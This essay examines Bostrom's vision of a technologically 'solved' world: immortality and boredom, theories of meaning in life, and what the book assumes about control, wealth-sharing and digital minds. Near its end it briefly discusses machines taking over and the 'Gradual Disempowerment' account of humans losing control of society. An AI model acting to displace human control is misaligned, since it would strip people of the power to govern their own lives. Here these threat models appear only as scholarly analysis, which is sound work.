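1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) replies to both halves of the argument. It answers the claim that a fixed character runs out of categorical desires with the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and would probably never finish. That reply is weaker in a solved world, where machines have made the main discoveries and the remaining ones may be beyond her. The desire for love and friendship looks more durable, because friends keep living their own lives and there is always something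 new to care about.

In reply to the worry that our characters would change over an endless life, 1000-Word Philosophy suggests that we are like toddlers, who have good reason to live into adulthood even though they will then want things they can't imagine now. But adults have more projects to abandon than toddlers do, and a woman who has given forty years to the family farm may not want to become someone who finds farms tedious. Still, ordinary adults do outlive their ambitions, and hardly any seventy-year-olds think they should have died at thirty to keep the ambitions they had then.

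The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet would be better in a plastic utopia, because people could acquire the right psychology. They could also refuse the next dose, as Elina did, and the bet is much easier to accept if they can call it off at any time.

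### Tea and other repeatable pleasures

The philosopher John Martin Fischer's *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) disputes the assumption that all pleasures eventually wear out. Some pleasures do, and Fischer calls them self-exhausting. For example, a man who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can has no need to climb it again. But people can enjoy good food, sex and music again and again, provided they leave suitable gaps and don't repeat them mechanically. A comment on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) makes the same point about strawberries. Eating them every six months may never be as good as the first time, but it isn't obvious that the pleasure keeps falling.

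Bostrom answers the worry about running out of truths in much the same way. A reader might get nothing more from Shakespeare's works after a few decades of study, but a person can keep enjoying tea. The 162,330th cup, which he imagines someone drinking on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

The number works out at a little over two cups a day from birth, and is exactly one more than Peer's total of table legs. Bostrom presumably meant this as a joke, but it makes one wonder why carving so many table legs is horrifying and drinking so many cups of tea is comforting, when Peer enjoys carving at least as much as anyone enjoys tea.

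The best explanation is probably that a cup of tea takes ten minutes and goes with a novel or a conversation, while carving fills Peer's day. Yudkowsky thinks people are right not to be bored by very basic repetition, such as breathing, which supports everything else they do, or by very general activities, such as thinking, which take endlessly different forms. He thinks they need novelty in the activities between these two, which occupy their time. On this view, tea could be a good part of an interesting life for ever, but a life with nothing else in it would be much like Peer's.

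Bostrom contrasts the enjoyment of tea with the interest of a profound discovery, and argues that life could stay good after it had become less interesting. Matthew Sternberg, who hosts a podcast on death and the meaning of life, takes a similar view. He agrees with Fischer that repetition can't exhaust what is valuable in itself, so an immortal life would still be worth living, but he thinks it would lack many goods that mortals enjoy. Whether the tea makes up for the lost interest depends on how much each is worth, and Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh different sources of value against one another.

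A defender of Williams could also object that small pleasures such as tea don't give people a reason to stay alive. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, distinguish several kinds of immortality and boredom and reject the claim that immortality must be boring. They also distinguish wanting the pleasure of a warm chocolate-chip cookie for oneself from wanting one's child to enjoy it. A parent's hopes for a child are a more plausible reason to go on living than a cookie is, and they need not run out in a world that still has children.

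### How much there is to discover

Yudkowsky asked in *Fun Theory* (2002) whether people would ever run out of fun, and he returned to the question in a 2008–2009 series of essays, also called *Fun Theory*. He complains in the series that conservatives routinely treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending life.

Yudkowsky starts from the problem that learning is fun but uses up fun. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers that certain sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave almost everything else alone, an idea that is useful well beyond the cube. A larger cube is still a puzzle, but the idea is no longer new. Clever people learn such lessons faster, which might seem to leave them less fun, but larger minds can also enjoy kinds of problem that smaller ones can't. A chimpanzee, for example, can't understand the cube at all. Solving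 some problems also brings others within reach. Yudkowsky therefore hopes that people could keep finding new things by becoming more intelligent.

He roughly estimates that the number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows as 2^N. Even if the number worth solving grew only as N², he thinks there would be more fun than anyone could handle. Whether that is true depends on how much faster larger minds work. Under the N² rule, a mind ten times larger has a hundred times as many good problems. If it also works ten times as fast, it takes ten times as long to finish them. If it works a hundred times as fast, it finishes them in the same time as the smaller mind. Nobody knows how quickly the number of good problems or the speed of thought would grow with a mind's size.

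Growth would also run up against the limits on matter and energy, and people who grew far enough might no longer be themselves.

The supply of truths may have no such limit. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a computer program of a given size can take and still stop. For very simple machines with one to four internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. No single method can find all the answers, which suggests that larger machines keep doing something new. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is inconclusive, and that spending eternity on slightly larger machines may not sound like an adventure.

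A comment on the essay argues that if people could copy an insight directly from one brain to another, learning it slowly would feel like pretending. Only insights that were new to everybody would then be fun, and the universe may not contain enough of them for everyone. This may be true for people who want to be the first to discover something, but others enjoy solving crosswords even though the setters already know the answers.

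Yudkowsky also thinks people would be wrong to edit boredom away. He ranks it with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for the best method and then use it forever without getting bored. Evolution gave people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but he thinks they now want it for its own sake. Bostrom considers a similar origin for the value people place on interestingness. He compares values that start as means and become ends to flywheels.

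Commenting on the essay, Robin Hanson doubted that most people share this taste for constant discovery. He thought many seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want novelty mainly as a sign of status. Another reader pointed out that plenty of people still enjoy *Mario Kart* after playing it thousands of times. If constant discovery appeals mainly to people who write essays about the far future, a life without it may be boring only by their standards. Bostrom seems aware of the danger of generalizing from one's own tastes, and jokes that people who inquire into the most fulfilling human life have usually concluded that it is a philosopher's.

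### Finer standards and the kaleidoscope

Alexander reports that Bostrom is unsure whether a billion years would exhaust all possible art, but suggests that whenever people ran short, they could also adjust their standards to notice finer differences. Bostrom writes that with enough aesthetic appreciation, "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks".

Connoisseurs already do something like this. A pianist hears two quite different performances where a beginner hears the same sonata twice, and the differences she hears are real. But an engineer could also make someone delight in differences that hardly matter. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a video game new whenever its colours change slightly. They would never be bored, but we would think they were doing the same thing for ever. Every table leg has a slightly different grain, so even Peer's table legs would count as varied if the standard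 were fine enough. As Alexander explains it, the art at this stage only has to keep people from feeling that their happiness is cheating, and needn't be interesting in itself. That makes the reply easier to defend, but it no longer shows that life would stay interesting.

Bostrom's last reply is about people who have stopped growing altogether. He thinks their lives could be like "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules, rather than an everlasting rut. Anything with a finite number of parts has a finite number of arrangements, so the patterns would eventually repeat, but the number can be so large that this hardly matters. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so a well-shuffled pack is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before.

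But things can become dull long before they repeat. Children put down a real kaleidoscope after a few minutes, and a shuffled pack of cards isn't interesting just because its order is new. People play cards together for fifty years because different hands pose different problems and the other players are their friends. A life with fixed limits could stay interesting in the same way if its changes affected what people had to think about and whom they cared for. Many old people still enjoy the same garden, card game and family gossip, but the longest verified human life is 122 years, so we don't know whether that enjoyment would last much longer.

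## What would make a life meaningful in a solved world

Someone who had enjoyed the same garden and friends for a thousand years could still wonder whether her life had meaning, even if she wasn't bored or unhappy and had plenty to do. Most philosophers think the meaning of a person's life is a separate matter from how much she enjoys it.

### Purpose, meaning and the feeling of meaning

Bostrom described a purpose to Greenberg as something worthwhile that a person has to work towards for some time, using their abilities. People also use the word for any aim that organises someone's days, worthwhile or not. A man who spends twenty years suing his neighbour over a hedge has a purpose in this looser sense, but hardly anyone would think it made his life significant. A life can also gain significance without a purpose. Van Gogh's paintings won most of their admirers after his death, when he no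 longer had any aims, and some philosophers think this made his life more meaningful.

Philosophers distinguish the meaning of life, or whether humanity as a whole has a point, from meaning in life, which one person's life can have more or less of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), revised in 2026, reports wide agreement that meaning in life is good for its own sake and differs from both happiness and moral goodness. Someone in Nozick's experience machine could be happy, but few people think her life there would be meaningful. A dancer can make her life more meaningful by becoming excellent at dancing, which has nothing to do with moral virtue. Philosophers agree less about what meaning is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* divides the idea into three questions: whether a life makes sense, whether it has a purpose, and whether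 it is significant.

A life can feel meaningful without being meaningful. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and that engineers in a plastic utopia could easily produce such feelings. So utopians need never feel that their lives are meaningless, but the worry is that their sense of meaning would be mistaken.

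Subjectivists reject this comparison because they think meaning depends on a person's own attitudes. On one version, the more a person achieves the goals she ranks highest, the more meaningful her life is. An engineer could then make anyone's life meaningful by editing their desires to fit their circumstances, as the warden did to satisfy his prisoner. Critics of subjectivism use examples such as a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Some subjectivists accept that his life could be meaningful. Accepting this has little practical effect today because nobody lives like that, but in a plastic world anyone could choose to.

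### Metz's theory

Bostrom tests utopia mainly against the theory that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz set out in his 2013 book *Meaning in Life*. In *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, Metz (2014) summarises the theory as the view that a life is meaningful insofar as "it positively orients rationality toward basic conditions of human existence".

He uses "rationality" broadly, for any thought, choice or feeling that responds to judgement. Basic conditions are those that explain much else about human life. Metz's summary in *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (Morioka 2015) gives examples. Space-time and gravity are basic to the environment people live in, communication and labour to the development of the species, and character to the way a particular person lives. A person can be positively oriented towards such things by discovering, protecting or appreciating them. On this view,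 Einstein's life counts as highly meaningful because he used his reason to find out how space and time work.

Kershnar (2014), in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, quotes a version of Metz's theory under which people must not pursue meaning by sacrificing others in degrading ways. Metz also thinks a life as a whole can have meaning beyond the meaning of its parts, for instance when bad early years lead to good later ones.

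Results matter too, as Metz shows with the example of someone digging a ditch to help his community. The digging has some meaning from its aim alone. It has more if the ditch is likely to help people, and more still if it actually does. In a solved world, a machine could dig a better ditch sooner. He might even struggle to keep the aim, since it is hard to dig in order to help people when you know your digging won't help them.

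Part of Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that utopians would fail this requirement, since people whose efforts were entirely redundant would produce no value. The philosopher Iddo Landau argues that Metz's examples of meaningful lives rely on good consequences more than Metz would like. If Landau is right, clever reasoning and good intentions would do less to make up for the utopians' inability to produce value.

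But a person can produce value without making a difference to the outcome. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient while an equally good surgeon stands by, ready to take over. The patient would have lived without her, but she still saved him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that if the universe already contains infinite value, nobody can add to the total, so perhaps no life has any meaning. Some philosophers reply, similarly, that meaning comes from being the source of some value, whether or not the total increases.

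On that view, a utopian who cooks dinner for her friends has produced something good, even though a machine would have fed them if she hadn't. The reply is weaker if the machine's dinner would have been far better, because then her friends lose something when she cooks. It is strongest when the human and the machine would do about equally well, or when her friends particularly want her to cook.

### Love, and lives without hardship

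Kershnar objected that Metz's theory seems to favor intellectuals. He gave the example of a peasant woman in a Jewish village who leaves the deep questions to her rabbi and has a good marriage, three happy daughters and nine healthy grandchildren. Kershnar thinks her life is more meaningful than that of a superb violinist and philosopher whose ideas are widely read but who has little love or laughter in her life. Metz is not sure, but he agrees that the peasant's life has plenty of meaning, because he regards love as a set of rational abilities. People who love someone imagine what that person's life is like, share their joys and sorrows, take pride in what they do, and trust them enough to be vulnerable.

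The peasant's life would survive in utopia much better than the philosopher's, because nobody has to be the best in the world at anything to have grandchildren and laugh with them. However, Metz's account of love also includes acting for the other person's sake in ways likely to improve her life. A grandmother in a solved world could do much less of that. She couldn't nurse the children through measles or save up for their schooling, though she could still give them her company if they wanted it.

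Good later years would also grow out of bad early ones less often. People who had lived through the old world might have turned an illness or a bereavement into something valuable, but a person born into bliss would have no hardship to redeem. Metz holds that people should try to get good out of bad things that have already happened but should not cause bad things for that purpose, so parents shouldn't arrange hardship for their children. The same principle counts against Bostrom's scheme in which one person pledges to be sad until another climbs Everest.

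### Wolf's requirement of active engagement

The American philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argued in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. It arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and both are necessary. Someone who loves smoking pot all day lacks a worthy object, while a charity worker who is bored by her own good works lacks the attraction.

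Wolf also requires the relationship to be active. A person has to create, protect, promote or honour the valuable thing, or actively affirm it in some other way. Recognising its value and feeling warmly towards it isn't enough. In her 2010 book of the same title, Wolf added that one must be "able to do something about it or with it".

One of her examples would be hard to carry over into a solved world. She describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume, so that the wings will stand out at a good angle in the next day's parade. She does it out of love, not for her own benefit or from duty. If a machine could make better wings, she would have a reason to sew them herself only if it mattered who made them, as with a hand-knitted scarf.

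Wolf's view is also a problem for people who hope to fill utopia with games. She says that loving endless crossword puzzles doesn't make a person's life meaningful. A player could answer that chess or mountaineering deserves more love than crosswords do, and many people would agree. But then meaning depends on the merits of the particular game, so an artificial purpose isn't enough by itself.

Honouring seems the most promising item on Wolf's list. A utopian who learns a Bach cantata, sings it every Easter and teaches it to her neighbours is doing something with it, even though a machine could sing it better. Wolf would exclude someone who only lay on a sofa admiring it. Wolf has also used a stricter formula, in which a meaningful life is "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* quotes this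 formula from a 2014 book and interprets it as requiring some benefit beyond the person herself. On this reading, the singing would have to do her neighbours or someone else some good.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom thinks people could have meaningful lives without producing anything. As Hammerton reports it, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Part of what makes a life meaningful is that the person is oriented towards the good.
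2. One way to be oriented towards the good is to produce more of it.
3. Another way is to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good that already exists.
4. Deep redundancy prevents people from producing good, but not from loving it.
5. A solved world would have more good in it to love, and would give people better opportunities to love it.

Bostrom then asks why this isn't enough to make utopian lives meaningful.

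Metz's work offers some support for the third step. In the summary that Morioka published, Metz lists expressing appreciation among the ways to engage positively with the basic conditions of life, alongside discovering and protecting them. If appreciation counts, utopians would lose only some of the meaning his theory allows. Other philosophers have recently questioned whether meaning requires people to do anything. Some argue that being loved can make a life more meaningful, and Scripter, who worried about displaced truckers, has argued that simply resting can.

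Bostrom could also explain why appreciation seems a poor substitute for action today. We think badly of a man who admires the sunset while a swimmer drowns in front of him, because he ignores the swimmer. In a solved world nobody needs rescuing, so a person can spend the evening looking at the sky without neglecting anyone.

Still, Metz thinks that creating a great work of art gives a life more meaning than appreciating someone else's. Bostrom might answer that utopians would appreciate art far more deeply than anyone can now, and for far longer. But this probably wouldn't help. We would not say that a visitor to the Picasso museum had a life with the kind of significance Picasso's had, no matter how long she stayed or how much she understood.

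Plasticity raises a further problem. Metz holds that thoughts contribute less to meaning, or nothing at all, if an outside power such as a mad scientist controls them. Bostrom expects technology to improve people's capacity for appreciation, so it matters whether that appreciation would be their own. A woman who knowingly asks for a better ear for music doesn't seem very different from one who takes lessons. She would be closer to the scientist's victim if designers had decided before her birth that she would adore Bach. Children today don't choose the music their parents play either, but they can grow to hate it, which a designed taste might not allow.

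### Meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose

Bostrom's own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", goes beyond this reply. According to his definition, as quoted by a reader on Goodreads, for a purpose to be the meaning of someone's life, it must be encompassing for her, she must have strong reason to embrace it, and that reason must come from a context of justification outside her "mundane existence".

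"Purpose" here has to include more than tasks that require effort, or utopians would have none. In a passage from the book quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Bostrom writes that people who name the meaning of their life are declaring "what they're about, what they stand for, and what they are ultimately up to". Loving the good could be a purpose in this wider sense, even though nobody ever finishes doing it.

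A purpose is encompassing if it takes up enough of a person's time and energy to shape how she lives. Playing golf on Sundays usually isn't encompassing, but being a nun is. "Transcendental" refers to the source of the reason for the purpose. Someone who takes up a cause because it helps him sleep has a reason from within his ordinary life, while a command from God would be a reason from outside it. The definition doesn't mention God, however, and Hammerton says Bostrom's theory allows virtuously loving and appreciating the good as one route to meaning.

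Ines, a hypothetical utopian, is three hundred years old and has decided to get to know the people who lived before the world was solved. More than a hundred billion people have been born so far. Even if records survive for only one in a hundred, getting to know one person a day would take her over two and a half million years. Machines have already written an excellent biography of each one, so she isn't adding to anyone's knowledge. She reads what they wrote, visits the places they lived, and talks about them with her friends at dinner.

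Her purpose is encompassing because it determines which languages she learns, where she travels and whom she knows. She has a reason to embrace it, since many of the dead worked and suffered to build the world she enjoys, and gratitude seems an appropriate response. That reason is also external in the way Bostrom requires, because it comes from what the dead did and would still apply if she had plenty of other ways to fill her time. Collecting string with the same devotion would be just as encompassing, but she would have no strong reason to do it. If she remembered the dead for only one evening a year, she would still have a reason to do so, but the purpose would no longer be encompassing.

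The definition, as quoted in the reader, requires a "strong" reason but doesn't specify whether it must be strong compared with a person's other reasons or strong in absolute terms. Gratitude gives Ines some reason to remember the dead, but few people would blame her if she gave it up after a century and went sailing. As one of Bostrom's quiet values, it might be strong compared with her other reasons, but it would still be weak compared with a parent's reason to feed a hungry child. Whether utopians can have meaningful lives may depend on which kind of strength is required. A religious believer has less trouble with this condition, since a command from God would presumably be a strong reason in either sense.

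Hammerton thinks Bostrom's theory combines familiar elements in a somewhat original way and deserves to be considered alongside its rivals, but he complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against them. Ines's life would have little meaning under several rival theories. Consequentialists, who judge a life by its good effects, would find hardly any in hers. Those who think meaning comes from creativity would point out that she creates almost nothing. Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning is tied to work, and Ines has never had a job. A subjectivist would accept her life as meaningful, but would accept the string collector's just as readily.

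Hammerton allows that Bostrom may not have meant to go deeply into technical value theory. Bostrom has shown that at least one plausible theory lets utopians have highly meaningful lives. That answers anyone who says a solved world must be meaningless, but someone deciding whether to help build such a world would also want to know whether the theory is true. One review excerpted on Overcoming Bias similarly complains that the book surveys all the possible answers and avoids the harder task of making specific predictions.

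### Weighing meaning against everything else

Bostrom argues that utopian lives might still be better than ours even if the critics are right that they would be short of meaning, because they would be so rich in pleasure, beauty and other goods. Hammerton's complaint about the lack of any method for weighing values matters most here.

Suppose a fairly good life today scores 5 for happiness and 6 for meaning, while a utopian life scores 20 for happiness and only 2 for meaning. Which life is better depends on how we combine the scores.

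| Way of combining the scores | Life today | Utopian life | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 11 | 22 | Utopian |
| Count meaning four times, then add | 29 | 28 | Today |
| Multiply them | 30 | 40 | Utopian |
| Rule out any life with less than 3 for meaning | Passes | Fails | Today |

The verdict changes from row to row even though nobody disputes the scores. It also depends on the score for meaning. If Bostrom's reply succeeds and the utopian gets 6 for meaning, utopia wins on every row. If she gets only 1, she also loses when we multiply the scores.

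Hammerton may be asking for more than anyone can provide, since Metz doubts that there are firm principles for weighing meaning against other goods. As a rule of thumb, Metz suggests that a life with a decent amount of happiness, other objective goods and meaning is usually preferable to a life with only one of them, even in great quantity. Multiplying the scores for each good comes closest to this rule, because a zero for any of them makes the total zero. By Metz's rule, then, bliss might make up for a shortage of meaning but not for a complete lack of it.

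He also thinks meaning can be worth dying for. If a lifeboat is one seat short and you give up your place, you lose all future happiness but do something meaningful. This shows that people can sometimes reasonably put meaning above their own happiness, but it doesn't show how much happiness a given amount of meaning is worth. The example also depends on another person needing the seat.

We may also be overestimating how meaningful present lives are. Alexander observes that most people today aren't transforming society or pursuing a grand mission but just getting by, which they could also do in utopia. This undersells their lives a little, because, as Bostrom said to Greenberg, many people take pride in supporting a family or being useful to those around them, and they would lose this in utopia.

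Using a comfortable life to represent the present also makes the present look too good. Many people are in severe pain or die as children, and their lives may be low in both happiness and meaning. For them, a utopia with little meaning could be an improvement on every row of the table except the last, where both lives might fail. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Bostrom says that reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, should be one of the most important considerations in decisions about the future, and possibly the most important.

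### Giving up the search

David Chapman, who writes the blog Meaningness, thinks people go wrong by looking for absolute, eternal or cosmic meaning. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) considers what would happen if superintelligence solved all our problems. (A "eucatastrophe" is a sudden turn that averts disaster.) He argues that people who want this kind of meaning dismiss the meanings they actually find in life. When they don't find the kind they want, they conclude that nothing matters enough. In his view, "meaning is only ever right here and right now", and searching for it elsewhere is self-defeating because it distracts people from what is in front of them.

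Chapman applies this to the fear that people in a perfect world would have nothing to look forward to. He regards hope as a way of avoiding the present, since people who live for the future undervalue what is already happening. If superintelligence took away that future, they would have to stop living for it, and he thinks this might be good for them. He expects most meanings to survive and new ones to replace those that disappear, as they do now when a love affair or a public quarrel stops seeming important.

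If Chapman is right, Bostrom's third condition leads people to look for meaning in the wrong place, because it requires their reasons to come from outside everyday life. Ines could find meaning just by paying attention to the letter in her hand, without having to justify her interest in the dead.

This makes some sense as advice. People who keep checking whether they are enjoying a party usually enjoy it less, and checking for meaning may have a similar effect. But a philosopher can ask what makes lives meaningful without searching for meaning in her own. Chapman's claim about the present is also hard to reconcile with much that people find meaningful now. Wolf sewed the butterfly wings for a parade the next day, and the night's work would have made little sense if she had cared only about the experience of sewing. And if meaning is always in present experience, Chapman needs to explain what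 is wrong with a drug that makes a doorknob seem deeply significant.

His confidence that new meanings will appear rests on experience of a world in which people always had something useful to do. When one thing stopped mattering to them, something else usually needed their attention. We don't know whether people would keep finding new meanings if nothing needed their attention.

In a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, McCluskey notes that Bostrom briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey thinks this is a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones and can't see why Bostrom treats it as a minor detail. He sees the book as addressing the worries of people much like Bostrom, academics in rich Western countries. He expects that his own feelings about having a purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years.

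A story in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* fits his point well. A carpenter walks past an enormous oak without a glance because its wood is useless. The tree then appears to him in a dream and explains that it has lived so long because nobody could use it. A person who took the story to heart might not mind being redundant.

Such traditions don't all reject purpose, however. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to do his duty and fight, but without being attached to the fruits of his actions. Many Buddhists try to let go of craving, and some of them also vow to free every living being from suffering. These teachings mostly discourage clinging to results. That advice would help a utopian sing or garden without worrying that a machine could do it better. It would help less with choosing what to do, since Arjuna already had a war to fight and the Buddhist already has suffering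 beings to save.

Philosophers have raised a related challenge to Metz, who worked mainly from English-language philosophy. Four contributors to Morioka's collection work in the East Asian tradition, and Metz says such critics usually want their approach to replace his. He replies that it could usefully supplement his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar doubt about whether the desire for eternal fulfilment is basic to human nature, as some Western thinkers believe. The desire is common among people raised in Judaism, Christianity or Islam, but much rarer among those raised in Confucian, Hindu or traditional African cultures.

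If the need for a purpose varies in the same way, many people might adapt to a solved world more easily than Bostrom's readers expect. They could learn to be less attached to their purposes through years of practice, as monks already do, without needing engineers to edit their desires. But a culture can also teach people to put up with losing something valuable. Some people live contentedly without much attachment to purpose, which is evidence that it can be done, but weaker evidence that they aren't missing anything.

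## What the book assumes about control, distribution and other minds

Bostrom assumes that in his solved world AI is safe, government is good, everyone has a share of the wealth, and beings much like present humans remain in charge. Someone who has learned to sing without minding that a machine sings better still needs food, shelter and peace, and he assumes that she will always have them.

Bostrom makes these assumptions to isolate the question of value. A critic who objects that a tyrant would seize the machines may be right, but hasn't addressed whether a life without necessity would be worth living. Setting the practical problems aside is sensible as long as solving them wouldn't change what that life is like. A couple can ask whether they would enjoy living by the sea before they work out how to pay for a house there. But if they could afford it only by taking in lodgers, they would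 need to ask whether they would enjoy living there with lodgers.

Bostrom's remarks suggest that government may be a case of this kind. He told Greenberg that alignment is a technical problem for people who are good at mathematics and computer science to figure out, but that governance has no clever little answer and takes continuous effort by many people. If governance does depend on continuous effort, people can't solve it once and keep the solution, as they might with alignment.

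### Coordination and population

Bostrom discusses some of the politics his world would need, such as worldwide limits on population. These limits might be necessary to keep everyone rich, and settling space would not remove the need for them. Smith quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom wrote that even rapid space colonisation could not keep up with "a free-breeding population of uploads", meaning minds that run as software and can copy themselves.

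The arithmetic supports Bostrom, because a steadily growing population eventually outgrows the space a civilisation can reach. If a civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed, its space grows eightfold each time the period of expansion doubles. A population that grows by only 1% a year multiplies about 21,000-fold every thousand years, and the number of uploads could double in an afternoon.

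A limit on copying would be hard to enforce without watching everyone, because a person could break it on a private computer. In an earlier paper about dangerous technologies, Bostrom imagined surveillance on this scale, using a collar called a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads everything its wearer sees and hears. He told Greenberg that he chose the name to emphasise how Orwellian the device is, but some people accused him of advocating it anyway. His gut sympathies are with "the punks" against the state, but he doesn't know which arrangement would make the future go best. He said universal monitoring could be a nightmare, or it could be like living in a village where everyone knows who cheats. But villagers can watch one another and move to the next village, and people under a world government might not be able to do either.

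Bostrom calls a world that is coordinated at the highest level a "singleton". He thinks it would most probably come about through AI, either because one actor became powerful enough to impose itself or because new technology made agreement easier. He knows of no very effective way to improve global coordination today, but he thinks some of the work may have to happen early, "before technological progress pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them", as Smith quotes him.

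### The values of one time and class

Writing on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson finds it "quite unlikely" that creatures like us would, as the book assumes, stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world full of far more capable beings. He would rather know what those beings would do. One of his readers compared such a world to a stable ecosystem, where a creature either contributes something or counts as a parasite, and asked what humans would contribute.

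Bostrom can accept that his world is unlikely, since he never argued otherwise. He could also reply to the reader that machines built to want people to flourish would not regard people as parasites. But a machine that devotes no resources to people has more left for growing, so the good government he assumes would also have to keep such machines from taking over.

Hanson's second objection is harder to set aside, because it concerns value itself. Like McCluskey, he thinks the book is about people much like its author, and he describes these people as left-leaning academics. Bostrom has little to tell someone who wants honour, the lamentations of conquered enemies, or countless descendants. Hanson compares the book's outlook to that of people in the Soviet Union who hoped to find aliens because they assumed such clever beings would be communists.

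Greenberg told Bostrom a story that fits Hanson's point, though he wasn't certain the story was true. A friend of his had asked a tribe, through a translator, about their afterlife. They said it was like normal life, except that the cows gave more milk. Bostrom replied that anyone who got there would soon imagine a further afterlife with sweeter fruit and softer beds, and that enough of these steps lead to a solved world. This is probably his best answer to Hanson too. People from any culture who kept getting what they asked for would eventually have to ask what to do next, even if their answers differed greatly from an Oxford philosopher's.

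Some of them, however, would never get what they asked for. Nobody need regret that the would-be conqueror has no real victims. The patriarch who wants a vast family is a harder case, because many societies have honoured that wish and the solved world would have to refuse it. A childless academic might hardly notice a cap on births, but it would deny the patriarch the main thing he lives for, which no amount of bliss, tea or golf could replace. So calling such a world "solved" involves a judgement about which problems matter.

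### Minds that are not human

Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine, finds it odd that Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. She calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens*, with desires left over from the African savanna, would rule a solved universe. She argues that anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change, and that most of its inhabitants would be new forms of life or minds without biological bodies. She therefore wonders which world Bostrom is writing about.

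This is slightly unfair to Bostrom. Plasticity is largely about people changing, and the main characters of the book's two long tales are a fox and a heater. The Independent describes his utopia as one for any conscious being, in which even AI has a chance at happiness. Bostrom told Coda Story that we need to envisage a future where "humans, animals, and AIs" of various kinds all live happily together.

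But welcoming other minds to utopia doesn't settle what would be good for them. Bostrom's "exoskeleton" of practical necessities fits humans, who have always had to find food and look after their teeth. A digital mind might never have had such a structure to lose. It might be one of a million copies and have to work out which achievements were its own. If its makers built it to work, it would have plenty of purpose, since machines do everything useful in Bostrom's world, but it might never be able to stop.

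That possibility bears on where the wealth comes from. Smith quotes Aldous Huxley's remark that every right is something we have at other people's expense, and that the machine is the only "other person" we can use with a good conscience. If some of the machines are conscious, Huxley's exception fails. Visitors to Bostrom's automated Disneyland would then have to ask how the machines that run it are treated.

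Engineers might avoid the problem by giving the heavy work to machines that feel nothing, if anyone can identify them. They might also build workers that love their work. This would be much better than building workers that hate it, but it resembles the case of the warden who edits his prisoner to love his cell. Bostrom does list the treatment of digital minds among the problems that people must solve before they reach the world he describes.

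Bostrom also has a practical reason to focus on humans, since the readers he hopes to prepare for choosing the future will presumably be human. But they would be choosing for other minds too. If copying digital minds takes few resources, they could soon far outnumber humans, and how humans spend their days would then be only a small part of what determines whether the future goes well.

### Who would get a share

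Smith objects that some people in utopia will be more equal than others, however equal everyone is supposed to be. He thinks the elites of Silicon Valley probably won't share their income with the people of Pakistan or Chad.

Bostrom told Coda Story that it seems fair for everyone to share the benefits if superintelligence goes well, because everyone would be exposed to its risks, including a farmer who has nothing to do with AI. That is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't explain why the owners of the machines would act on it.

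A more reassuring reply is that sharing would be cheap. Suppose AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and the owners kept 99% of it. The remaining 1% would be ten times today's economy. Divided equally, it would give everyone in a population of the present size about ten times today's average income. The poor could not buy the best beach, because there would be no more beaches than now, but they would be much richer than most people in rich countries are today. In a footnote in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander jokes that people who lacked whatever scarce things were fashionable would have to settle for planet-sized palaces and eternal bliss.

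People don't always do good things that would cost them little. Rich countries give well under 0.5% of their national income in official aid, though giving twice as much would hardly affect most of their citizens. People who live on the owners' 1% receive it only as long as the owners, or a government that can tax the owners, choose to provide it.

Smith sees this danger. He borrows an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks twentieth-century elites looked after the masses partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and farmers. Elites who no longer need the masses may abandon them.

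### How being needed protects people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general account of how people could lose control of their societies without any machine rebelling. It starts with a person in a rich country who can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers, mostly acting out of self-interest, grow, ship and serve it. They do this because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and the share of the economy that pays for labour had stayed near 60% for over a century when the paper appeared.

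States similarly depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without being forced. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

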